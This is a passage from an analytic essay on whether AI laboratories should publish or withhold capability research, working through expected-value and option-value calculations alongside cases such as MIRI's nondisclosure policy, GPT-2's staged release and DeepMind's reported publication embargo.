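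A threshold of 0.2 maximises expected value only if the gain in the good case is four times the loss in the bad case, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. With a loss of 98, the gain would have to be 392 instead of 102. Someone who expects enormous benefits from AI and only moderate harm could accept that ratio, but someone who thinks the bad case includes extinction could not.

A defender might answer that the low threshold corrects for bias, since laboratories that profit from secrecy will tend to underestimate p. This is reasonable, but the bias would have to be large. With the original figures, a threshold of 0.2 is right only if a laboratory that reports a p of 0.2 should believe it is 0.49.

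### When publication changes little

The default has a better defence when someone else would soon publish the same thing. Let the 100 units now stand for all the acceleration that comes from the method becoming public, whoever publishes it, and let k be the share that would not happen anyway. The expected value of publishing is then:

2 + k × [100p − 100(1 − p)] = 2 + k(200p − 100)

With k = 1 this is the original formula. At p = 0.4 it comes to 2 − 20k, so publishing is right if k is below 0.1.

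| k | Break-even value of p | Expected value at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | −18 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | −8 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | +1 |
| 0.02 | 0 | +1.6 |

A small k favours openness because it shrinks the large, uncertain effect of acceleration without reducing the small, certain benefit of scrutiny and use. At k = 0.02, publishing does no net harm even if faster progress is certainly bad, so the laboratory can ignore p. When k is about 0.033, the correct threshold is p = 0.2, even though the good and bad outcomes of acceleration are equally large.

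This assumes that the 2 units don't shrink with k. If the rival's paper would bring as much scrutiny and use, the value becomes k(200p − 98). At p = 0.4 that is −18k, a loss for every k above zero. So a small k helps the case for publishing only if this laboratory's paper offers something the rival's would not, such as better data or an easier check.

The Nature version of the R1 paper is a good candidate. By September 2025 other groups had published working replications, so the extra details probably sped up AI progress very little, but the safety tests and the reviewers' questions were new. In January 2025, k was higher for the recipe and probably higher still for the weights.

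Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to counterfactual reasoning applies here too, and the formula can quantify it. Suppose that five laboratories with the same method all have p = 0.4, and that each correctly puts its own k at 0.05 and expects a gain of 1 unit from publishing. If all five publish, the whole acceleration happens, with an expected loss of 20 units compared with none publishing. Even if each paper brings a separate 2 units of benefit from scrutiny and use, the total is 10 − 20 = −10.

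The calculation treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, but that behaviour depends partly on the rule. A policy of delaying papers, such as DeepMind's embargo on some of its research, raises k for other discoverers. As more laboratories publish by default, each one's k shrinks and publishing becomes easier to justify.

Small effects can also build on one another. o1 showed that reasoning models worked, R1 explained a way to train them, and DAPO made the training faster. Each publisher could take the earlier steps as given and count only the effect of its own. A well-known release may also influence what other companies publish. Tunstall called R1's peer review "a very welcome precedent" and Sun said that other firms should do the same. If they do, DeepSeek's decision will have had effects that the value of k for its own paper doesn't include.

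## MIRI's nondisclosure policy: withholding by default

In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, adopted the opposite default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish. MIRI worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and thought that AI smarter than humans could well destroy humanity if nobody solved that problem first.

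In *2018 Update*, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), wrote that most of MIRI's results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release those results". MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit from doing so. If the evidence for and against releasing a paper was evenly balanced, MIRI would keep the paper private.

### Why MIRI chose secrecy

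MIRI was trying to replace vague ideas about intelligence and goals with precise ones, a process Soares called "deconfusion". In its newest projects, MIRI was looking for an alternative to the usual foundations of machine learning, one that would produce systems people could understand and direct.

Soares used two examples from mathematics to explain why such work might speed up AI progress. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which shows how large the error can be but doesn't make the calculation faster. Probability theory can't identify a cat in a photograph by itself, but researchers relied on it to develop the neural networks that can. Soares thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might do harm if they were like probability theory. He thought it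 very hard to tell in advance which kind an insight would be, and concluded that MIRI should release its work cautiously and late.

He also thought the danger was greater if AGI was far away, because MIRI's ideas would have no time to influence capability research if existing methods were about to produce AGI. Bostrom (2017), by contrast, considered early work safe to publish because it would have spread anyway before the final stage. The two views are compatible if they concern different research. Many groups were looking for better training methods, but few were looking for new foundations, so others might not have found MIRI's results for a long time.

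Several of Soares's other reasons had little to do with acceleration. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to share. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. The new policy let them discuss an idea with colleagues first and assess its dangers later. Explaining unfinished work to outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders gained much from it. He compared MIRI's notes to Michael Faraday's laboratory journals on electromagnetism, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell reduced them to a few equations. Overall, he expected secrecy to make MIRI's research considerably faster.

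MIRI is therefore an imperfect example of withholding research because of acceleration, since it might have adopted much the same policy just to concentrate better. Such reasons can still affect whether to publish. If preparing the paper in the worked decision took time worth 3 units away from the laboratory's safety research, the value of publishing at p = 0.5 would fall from 2 to −1.

### What MIRI still published

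The policy applied to all areas of research. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that most of the work outside the new projects was also private by default, but staff had written up some of it. The public work included Cartesian frames, a way of describing an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner considers. MIRI warned readers that its public work did not represent its research as a whole.

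In practice the policy may have been looser than it sounds. One defender wrote that if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. The defender said the policy was meant to protect researchers from pressure to publish before they had made up their minds. A researcher outside MIRI, whose work MIRI funded, said that the policy had no direct effect and that nearly all of that work was public.

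### The costs

Soares listed five drawbacks in advance and expected them to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, it would help other researchers less, it would get less useful criticism, donors would have less to judge it by, and keeping secrets would take effort and strain relationships. He hoped to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about helping other researchers less, but thought MIRI would probably face the other three in full.

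Money was less of a problem than he had feared, at least at first. By December, MIRI had received about $6.4 million in 2020, mostly from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and it skipped its usual winter fundraiser. Small donors had less information for judging MIRI's work. One commenter later said that secrecy might suit an organisation with a few large private donors but was a poor way to raise money from the public.

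The loss of criticism seems to have been more serious. Thomas Kwa worked at MIRI from September 2022 to September 2023, on a small team that Soares advised. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses how secrecy affected the project. Soares kept most of his technical views from the team because he thought them too close to insights about capabilities. The team needed his approval to pass on what he did share, though Soares later said he had left such decisions to one member's judgement. Before sharing an idea of their own, the researchers had to work out which parts came from him, which Kwa said discouraged them from sharing anything. When they finally showed their work to an outside researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if he had heard them earlier.

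The team worried that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. In a later discussion, a team member roughly estimated a 15 per cent chance that the way of thinking was useful for building more capable AI. If it was, they put the chance of its spreading at 15 per cent if the team was careful and 50 per cent if it talked to many people. The chance that it was both useful and spread was therefore about 2 per cent with care and 7.5 per cent without. The team had earlier put the chance of usefulness at 45 per cent, which would triple both results. Even a small danger could make the project harmful overall, because an inexperienced team also had little chance of a major success.

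Kwa concluded that the team had been too cautious for the evidence it had. He suggested working in public until a project produces impressive results and then going private. This would bring in criticism when a project most needs it. The approach would work if progress is gradual, but it would fail if an early, unimpressive idea turned out to be the important one, a worry Soares had about probability theory.

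Secrecy can also conceal failures. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* says that in some areas nobody outside MIRI really knows what it has tried or how the attempts turned out. Other alignment researchers are the people most likely to repeat MIRI's failures, so hiding those failures mostly slows safety research.

### How MIRI judged the research

By the end of 2020, MIRI no longer had enough hope in the new projects to keep them as its main effort. Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had done the work badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. The work had also moved too slowly for a field he thought was working against a deadline.

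It's hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to the research's failure. The speedup Soares expected from secrecy in 2018 evidently wasn't enough for the research to succeed, but it might have failed in public too. If the ideas didn't work, keeping them private probably did little to prevent faster AI progress, though MIRI couldn't have known that in advance.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who welcomed the policy partly because "it generates data for the community about what the consequences are". The policy has generated less data than he hoped, because outsiders can't judge whether MIRI was right to withhold its results without seeing them.

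### From private papers to a ban on research

MIRI changed strategy again in 2023. It had become more pessimistic about finding technical solutions in time, and had found the public and policymakers more receptive than it expected. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. The following year, according to its newsletter (MIRI, 2024), it parted ways with its researchers on the foundations of agency. One reader found this odd, since the point of a halt is to give people time for such research.

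MIRI's technical governance team then drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

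Such a ban would go further than a rule about publication because it would stop researchers from doing the work at all. A laboratory could not lawfully develop the training method in the worked decision, so it would have no new method to publish or withhold. Scher and colleagues cite existing US restrictions on publishing nuclear research as one of several precedents for the powers governments would need.

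They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but give three reasons for it:

- Better algorithms steadily undermine a limit on computing power. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring its training.
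- Progress sometimes jumps. One estimate credits the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with cutting the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' normal progress.
- A different approach to AI might need far less computing power, and limits on chips would then do little.

Inspectors can count chips, but they would find it much harder to track a training method that anyone can copy.

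The proposal also responds to a weakness in MIRI's earlier policy, which bound only MIRI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One institute withholding its research presumably delays the field much less than that, unless the institute has found something nobody else is close to finding. But an agreement needs political will, which Scher and colleagues accept doesn't yet exist.

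### Conjecture, Anthropic and a call for silence

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, published its internal policy on hazardous information in 2022. The policy classed projects as secret, private or public, and only chosen individuals could know about the secret ones. This system lets a company protect its riskiest work without applying the same restrictions to everything, but someone still has to judge how risky each project is before its results are known.

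Anthropic had a narrower rule. It published safety research, but in a March 2023 statement of its views on safety, it said it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because it didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities. Its redactions to METR's report in November 2026 extend this reasoning from methods to evidence of how fast its own research was going. Unlike MIRI, Anthropic sells products of its private research, and these can prompt competitors to look for the method, as o1 did.

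In 2024 a post on an online forum for alignment researchers went further than any of these policies. Its author argued that almost any idea about AI might help capabilities more than alignment, because more people work on capabilities and alignment is harder. The author concluded that researchers should share ideas privately with people they trust, or keep quiet. The author later made an exception for some work on what goals an AI should have, rather than how to give it those goals.

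The replies were mostly critical. One researcher supposed that there were ten capability researchers for every safety researcher, all equally able. If every safety researcher switched to capabilities, the capability effort would grow by only 10 per cent, whereas if secrecy halved the productivity of safety research, safety would lose 50 per cent. The 50 per cent figure was only an assumption, but on this comparison, safety papers would have to be much more useful to capability researchers than their own work for secrecy to be worthwhile.

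The post's defenders thought some safety papers were useful enough to advance capabilities. They pointed to a technique for training language models on human ratings of their answers, which helped OpenAI turn its models into popular products. Soares had similar concerns about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Others replied that such cases are rare, because ideas that advance capabilities are hard to come up with and researchers ignore most new ideas until someone has tested them.

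Another critic worried that if safety researchers stopped publishing, universities would have little reason to take the subject seriously, and academic support had helped persuade governments to act. Governments had also become more interested in AI risk because they could see capabilities advancing. Withholding research might therefore slow capabilities slightly but make regulation less likely, and regulation could slow them far more. Nobody in the discussion measured these effects, but MIRI's experience in 2023 is some evidence that visible advances make governments more interested, because the release of ChatGPT and the public debate that followed persuaded it that governments might act.

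### The precautionary principle

People who withhold research by default often appeal to some form of the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health policy. The weak form holds that a lack of conclusive evidence of harm is not a good reason to refuse precautions. A laboratory that accepts this may withhold a paper before anyone proves it dangerous, but it doesn't have to. The weak form only rules out arguing that a paper is safe to publish because nobody has shown that it does harm.

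The strong form of the precautionary principle requires precautions whenever serious harm is possible, even if the evidence is speculative and the precautions are expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), objects that this forbids every option, because precautions carry risks of their own. The strong form forbids publishing the training method, because that might hasten a disaster, and also forbids withholding it, because that might delay a cure while people die of the disease. People usually miss the contradiction because they look at only one of the two dangers.

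The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He would have people choose the option with the best worst case only when three conditions, taken from John Rawls, hold: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that people don't base the decision on absurd fears.

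A laboratory might well meet the condition about probabilities. The condition about gains is harder to meet, since faster progress may bring cures sooner, which matters a great deal to people dying of the diseases they would treat. On the time-neutral view, though, a short delay in getting those cures loses very little.

### The default in the worked decision

MIRI would want a specific safety benefit before releasing the training method, and the 2 units of benefit from general scrutiny would hardly qualify. Suppose the laboratory applies this default by publishing only if p, its credence that faster progress is good, is at least 0.8. At p = 0.7 it withholds the method and gives up an expected gain of 42 units. A threshold of 0.8 is right only if the loss in the bad case is four times the gain in the good case, which would mean a loss of 408 units against a gain of 102. A second laboratory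 that published unless it was at least 80 per cent sure that faster progress was bad would disagree with the first at every p between 0.2 and 0.8, even if they shared the same beliefs.

A laboratory that has no value for p can use a decision rule that doesn't need one, such as maximin or minimax regret. Under maximin, it chooses the option whose worst outcome is best. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between an option's outcome and the best outcome available in the same circumstances.

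| | Faster progress is good | Faster progress is bad | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | +102 (regret 0) | −98 (regret 98) | −98 | 98 |
| Withhold | 0 (regret 102) | 0 (regret 0) | 0 | 102 |

Maximin favours withholding, because 0 is better than −98. Minimax regret favours publishing, because 98 is smaller than 102.

Maximin and minimax regret differ in how they treat a missed benefit. If the laboratory withholds the method and faster progress would have been good, the result under maximin is 0, with nothing subtracted for the missed 102 units. A laboratory following maximin would therefore withhold the method even if it were 99 per cent sure that faster progress was good, or if the possible gain were a million units. Under minimax regret, the missed 102 units count as much as 102 units of damage.

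Minimax regret favours publishing only narrowly. With two options and two possible circumstances, it picks the same option as expected value at p = 0.5, where publishing leads by 2 units. If publication also reduced a careful leader's margin by 10 units, the largest regret would be 108 for publishing and 92 for withholding, so the rule would favour withholding.

Maximin has a less obvious weakness here, because the table measures outcomes relative to withholding, which therefore scores 0 in both columns. Suppose that faster progress is good only because a pandemic is coming that better AI could help to stop, and that the pandemic makes the world 300 units worse whatever the laboratory does. If faster progress is good, withholding then leads to −300 and publishing to −198. If faster progress is bad, there is no pandemic, and the outcomes are still 0 for withholding and −98 for publishing.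 Maximin now favours publishing, because its worst case is −198, compared with −300 for withholding. The regrets are still 98 for publishing and 102 for withholding, because the pandemic lowers both options equally. A laboratory that wants to avoid the worst case therefore has to consider how bad things could get if it keeps the method private.

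## GPT-2 and DeepMind's embargo: delaying publication to keep the choice open

A laboratory can publish a paper later but can't take one back, so when it is unsure whether to publish, it may prefer to wait, look for evidence and decide again. OpenAI did something like this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and in 2025 Google DeepMind was reportedly holding back some of its papers for six months.

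OpenAI was worried about misuse, and DeepMind reportedly wanted to stay ahead of its competitors. Neither acted on a belief about whether faster AI progress is good or bad. We can learn from the two cases how delay works as a method, but not whether slowing AI progress is a good idea.

### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version could continue an opening for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that OpenAI would release only a much smaller version, because people might use the full one to produce fake news, spam or abuse in bulk. OpenAI also kept the training data and training code private. It called this an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

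| Date in 2019 | Largest version open to everyone |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion (the full model) |

OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower parameter counts for the three smaller versions. The date of the last release comes from Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The plan to release GPT-2 in stages did not come until May, as MIT Technology Review noted. From May, OpenAI also gave the two largest versions to selected partners to study before their public release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

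By August, researchers at Cornell University had found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right 90 to 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. OpenAI said the credibility findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it still released the 774-million-parameter version.

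In November OpenAI had credibility scores for three sizes of GPT-2: 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The full model was barely more convincing than the 774-million version, which was already public, and this made OpenAI more inclined to release it. Another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

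OpenAI learned about misuse during those nine months, and the credibility scores seem to have influenced its decision. It is less clear what finding would have stopped the release. In August the company said a partner's results or misuse of the 774-million version might change its plan, but it set no threshold for either. Comparing each version only with the previous one also makes every increase look small. The score rose by 0.84 from the 355-million version to the full model, but that rise was spread over two releases. By November other groups had released larger models, and OpenAI said it was finishing the process partly to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

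### How replication weakened the delay

OpenAI knew from the start that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It hoped to limit how many would try and to give the field more time for discussion. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model.

Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate in Munich, was one of the first people to publicly try to replicate GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he describes spending about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros on his own copy of the full model, using free computing power from Google. He had never worked with this kind of model before. He announced that he would release his copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

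An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff didn't persuade Leahy to withhold his copy of GPT-2, but one with Buck Shlegeris of MIRI did. He still stood by most of his original case for release, but changed his mind because he thought somebody would eventually build something truly dangerous, and researchers should by then be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. *The Hacker Learns to Trust* reports that his copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest version OpenAI had released, so withholding it made no practical difference.

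Two master's students at Brown University, also new to language modelling, replicated GPT-2, which Leahy had not managed to do. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training their 1.5-billion-parameter copy at about $50,000 of cloud computing and report results similar to the original's on most datasets. They released the weights before OpenAI released its own, arguing that many others could replicate the model and that large language models were the best available tool for countering machine-written text.

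The delay lasted as long as it did partly because other capable groups cooperated. Hugging Face staged its releases in a similar way, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a comparable model called Grover. AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own model. But one unwilling group was enough to end the delay, and the students built their copy on Grover's code. Training costs later fell so far that by 2024, according to Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch cost around $20.

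A leak can be even quicker. In 2022, Stability AI let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, which leaked 12 days later (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). But serious research into a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### DeepMind's six months

On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

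Three former researchers said that DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that competitors could exploit, or results that made Google's Gemini model look bad. It also held back work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One current researcher could not imagine the company publishing Google's 2017 transformer paper now. This account of DeepMind's motives comes from current and former staff.

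Google had been moving this way for two years. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up* reported that in 2023 Google decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, partly in response to the suspicion that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. In the same article, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever says that his company had been "wrong" to share its research so openly, because AGI would be too powerful to give away. His argument about danger would justify keeping research private permanently.

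A fixed embargo also differs from waiting for evidence, because it gives Google a six-month lead on its rivals even if no new evidence appears in that time. Six months is long in this field, since DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months and DAPO improved on part of R1's training in two. By the end of an embargo, competitors may have worked out most of what the paper contains.

In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warns that the restrictions would hold back innovation. She doubts that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as readily as it did. AlphaFold may be a poor example, because the reported embargo covers strategic work on generative AI. And a publisher who thinks faster progress is bad would count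 slower innovation as a benefit.

The embargo evidently didn't give Google a lasting lead. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) described Google's models as uncompetitive with the best American ones on tests of intelligence and coding. Google might have been further behind without the embargo, but nobody outside the company can check this.

### What waiting is worth

Economists studying environmental decisions worked out the value of keeping a choice open in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who must decide whether to develop a natural area. The planner can develop the area later, but can't restore it after development. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

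Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who develops whenever the estimated average benefit is positive will develop too much, because the planner overlooks the chance to decide later. A planner who waits can develop if the news is good and preserve if it is bad. So the average benefit of developing now has to exceed the value of waiting, which may be well above zero. This holds even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. The gain from keeping the choice open is called option value.

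In the worked decision, publishing the training method now is worth +102 if faster progress is good and −98 if it is bad. Suppose waiting shrinks the acceleration from 100 units to 80, because the field advances in the meantime, but leaves the 2 units from scrutiny and use unchanged. Publishing late is then worth +82 or −78. Delay lowers the value by 20 units in the good case and raises it by 20 in the bad case, so at p = 0.5 publishing late has the same expected value as publishing now.

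If the laboratory learns while it waits whether faster progress is good or bad, half the time it will find that it is good and publish, for a gain of 82 units. The other half, it will withhold the method and get 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × 82 = 41 units, compared with 2 for publishing now, so the option value is 39.

Real evidence will be less reliable. Suppose it points the right way 60 per cent of the time. After favourable evidence, p = 0.6 and late publication is worth 0.6 × 82 − 0.4 × 78 = 18. After unfavourable evidence, p = 0.4 and late publication is worth −14, so the laboratory withholds. The two results are equally likely, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 18 = 9.

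If the laboratory learns nothing, p is still 0.5 at the end of the delay. Publishing late is then worth 0.5 × 82 − 0.5 × 78 = 2, the same as publishing now.

| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −38 | 2 | 42 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 24.6 | 41 | 57.4 |
| Wait for evidence that is right 60% of the time | 0 | 9 | 34 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 34 |

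At p = 0.7, waiting for the weaker evidence is a mistake. Unfavourable evidence would lower p only to about 0.61, and the laboratory would still publish. It would have postponed a probable gain for evidence that couldn't change its decision, at an average cost of 8 units. At p = 0.3 the same evidence could never persuade it to publish, so waiting comes to the same thing as withholding. (If the laboratory had only a range of credences, most of these figures would become ranges too.)

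A rival may publish the method first. Let q be the chance of this, and suppose it leaves the laboratory with an expected value of 0. If the laboratory would learn the truth by waiting, then waiting is worth (1 − q) × 41, which is less than the 2 from publishing now once q exceeds 95 per cent. If it would get evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time, waiting is worth (1 − q) × 9, and publishing now is better once q exceeds 78 per cent. If it would learn nothing, any chance that a rival will publish first is a reason to publish now. These figures assume that a rival's paper wouldn't bring the same scrutiny and use.

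These are high thresholds, but GPT-2 shows that a laboratory can reach them. Somebody released a copy before OpenAI finished releasing the model. With more than five replications in about six months, the chance of this was probably close to 78 per cent.

Waiting can also be worthwhile without any new information if people use the time to reduce the harm. Mint reports that in April 2026 Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Software companies used it to find and repair flaws in their own software before hackers could get a similar model. If such preparation cut the loss from late publication from 78 to 58, waiting would be worth 12 units at p = 0.5 even if the laboratory learned nothing. But software flaws can be found and repaired one at a time, whereas preparing for faster AI progress would mean improving safety research and strengthening institutions,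 and delaying one training method by a few months would probably not do much for either.

### Two models of how society learns

Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting if information arrives in the meantime. Two recent economic models of AI adoption differ in where they assume that information comes from, and lead to different conclusions about speed.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it does, some of the sectors that switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the danger look less likely, so the best plan is to start with a few sectors and add more at an increasing pace. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology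 that improves faster should spread more slowly.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans considers what happens if people discover the harms of AI by using it. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because it reveals the harms sooner, and that the case is stronger if society can later reverse the adoption.

Suppose, for illustration, that a technology has a 50 per cent chance of being dangerous, and that if it is, people have a 20 per cent chance of discovering the danger each year, however much they use it. After three years without such a discovery, the chance that the technology is dangerous has fallen to 34 per cent. Now suppose instead that the chance of discovery depends on use, and that a cautious society uses the technology a tenth as much, so the yearly chance is only 2 per cent. After three years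 without a discovery, the chance that the technology is dangerous is still 48 per cent, so the cautious society has learned almost nothing about the danger.

OpenAI's partners measured how convincing the full GPT-2's text was while the model was still private, but OpenAI could learn whether people would misuse the smaller versions only by releasing them. A laboratory can't easily release a training method at small scale first, because anyone who has the method can apply it to a model of any size they can afford.

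Much of the evidence about whether faster AI progress is good probably comes from AI progress itself. Bostrom, for example, expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. For the field as a whole, this supports Gans. But a single laboratory that withholds a single method hardly slows the field, and it can learn from what others build. Its position is closer to that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, where information arrives whatever the planner does. If every laboratory reasoned this way and waited for the others, the evidence would come more slowly for all. Gans's point about reversal doesn't support publishing either, since nobody can take back a published method.

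### Whether withholding can be undone

The case for delay also assumes that a laboratory can publish later without having lost much. But some of what it gives up by waiting can't be recovered.

A lab that delays publication may lose priority, the credit for being first. Leahy pointed out that a researcher's career can depend on this, so a delay gives researchers a reason to leave. Another Fortune (2026) article reports that DeepMind's losses of staff to rivals coincided with its stricter publication rules. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI, according to Zeki. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. Higher pay elsewhere could explain many of these moves, so the timing is weak evidence. But people who leave take their knowledge with them,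 even if their contracts limit what they may share. An embargo may therefore help the strongest competitors learn part of a method without the outside scrutiny that publication would bring.

Delay can also cause deaths that later publication can't undo. If withholding the method delays a treatment by one week, and the treatment would save 10,000 lives a year, about 190 people die who would otherwise have lived. The argument for waiting still stands, because the calculation can include such losses. In the worked decision, they are part of the 20 units lost by delaying if faster progress is good.

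The calculation may still overstate the value of delay, because it assumes that waiting also avoids 20 units of damage if faster progress is bad. If late publication did the full 98 units of damage, waiting for evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time would be worth 5 units at p = 0.5 instead of 9. Waiting would then be worse than publishing now if the delay reduced the benefit in the good case by more than 30 units.

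Temporary secrecy may also become a habit. In 2019 the digital-rights group EFF argued that OpenAI's decision endangered the norm of open publication in language research. OpenAI did release everything it had promised, but within four years Sutskever was calling its earlier openness a mistake, and the company never published the key details of o1's training. Commercial pressure probably explains more of this later secrecy than the GPT-2 experiment does. Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release, wrote in a retrospective quoted by Willison that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments rarely give back powers they acquire. It may be almost as hard to get a company to abolish a review committee.

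In the worked decision, a laboratory that delays gets 0 if it never publishes or if a rival publishes first. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the delay becomes permanent, the value of waiting for the weaker evidence falls from 9 units to 4.5. If there is also a separate 60 per cent chance that a rival publishes first, it falls to 1.8, and publishing now is slightly better.

### What a waiting publisher could observe

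In 2019, OpenAI could check whether readers believed GPT-2's articles, whether software could detect them and whether spammers had started using the model. It is much less clear what evidence a laboratory could look for to judge whether faster AI progress is good or bad.

Here, evidence that is right 60 per cent of the time means that a favourable observation is one and a half times as likely if faster progress is good as if it is bad. A laboratory might look at whether safety research keeps up with capabilities, whether governments pass and enforce useful rules, or whether AI is producing medicines that work. All of these are relevant but hard to interpret. A model that passes its safety tests may have hidden faults. A serious accident suggests that progress is too fast, but might also prompt safeguards that make later progress safer.

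The timing of harms is another problem. In the same retrospective, Clark wrote that people who forecast AI risks have a poor record of predicting when harms will come, how widespread they will be and how severe. Nine months was long enough to see whether spammers were using GPT-2. But the worst harms from faster progress might come years after a laboratory has to decide whether to publish, so six uneventful months would be likely even if faster progress was bad.

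The evidence a laboratory can collect during a short delay may therefore be only slightly more reliable than a coin toss. If it were right 52 per cent of the time, waiting would be worth 2.6 units at p = 0.5, and a 23 per cent chance of a rival publishing first would be enough to make publishing now better. Better measurement would help. Clark still supports the original GPT-2 announcement's recommendation that governments track AI capabilities systematically, and *GPT2, Five Years On* quotes his view that this is useful however the technology develops. But a laboratory could know how fast capabilities are growing and still not know whether the growth is good.

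A laboratory can more easily learn how close its rivals are, as OpenAI did when it counted the groups that had replicated GPT-2. Knowing this can settle whether to publish, since a close rival can make publishing worthwhile even at p = 0.4.

A laboratory that delays publication should write down in advance what would make it publish or withhold the work, and when it will decide. If it can't name any observation that would change its decision, waiting has no option value. Without written conditions, it can read almost any result as a reason to do what it already wanted. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral board to choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing access if they report unflattering results. The board could also check the evidence against the laboratory's written conditions.

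## Interpretability research: comparing safety gain with capability gain

A laboratory that expects to learn little by waiting can publish a finding if it would help safety research more than capability research. Researchers have debated this rule mostly in connection with interpretability.

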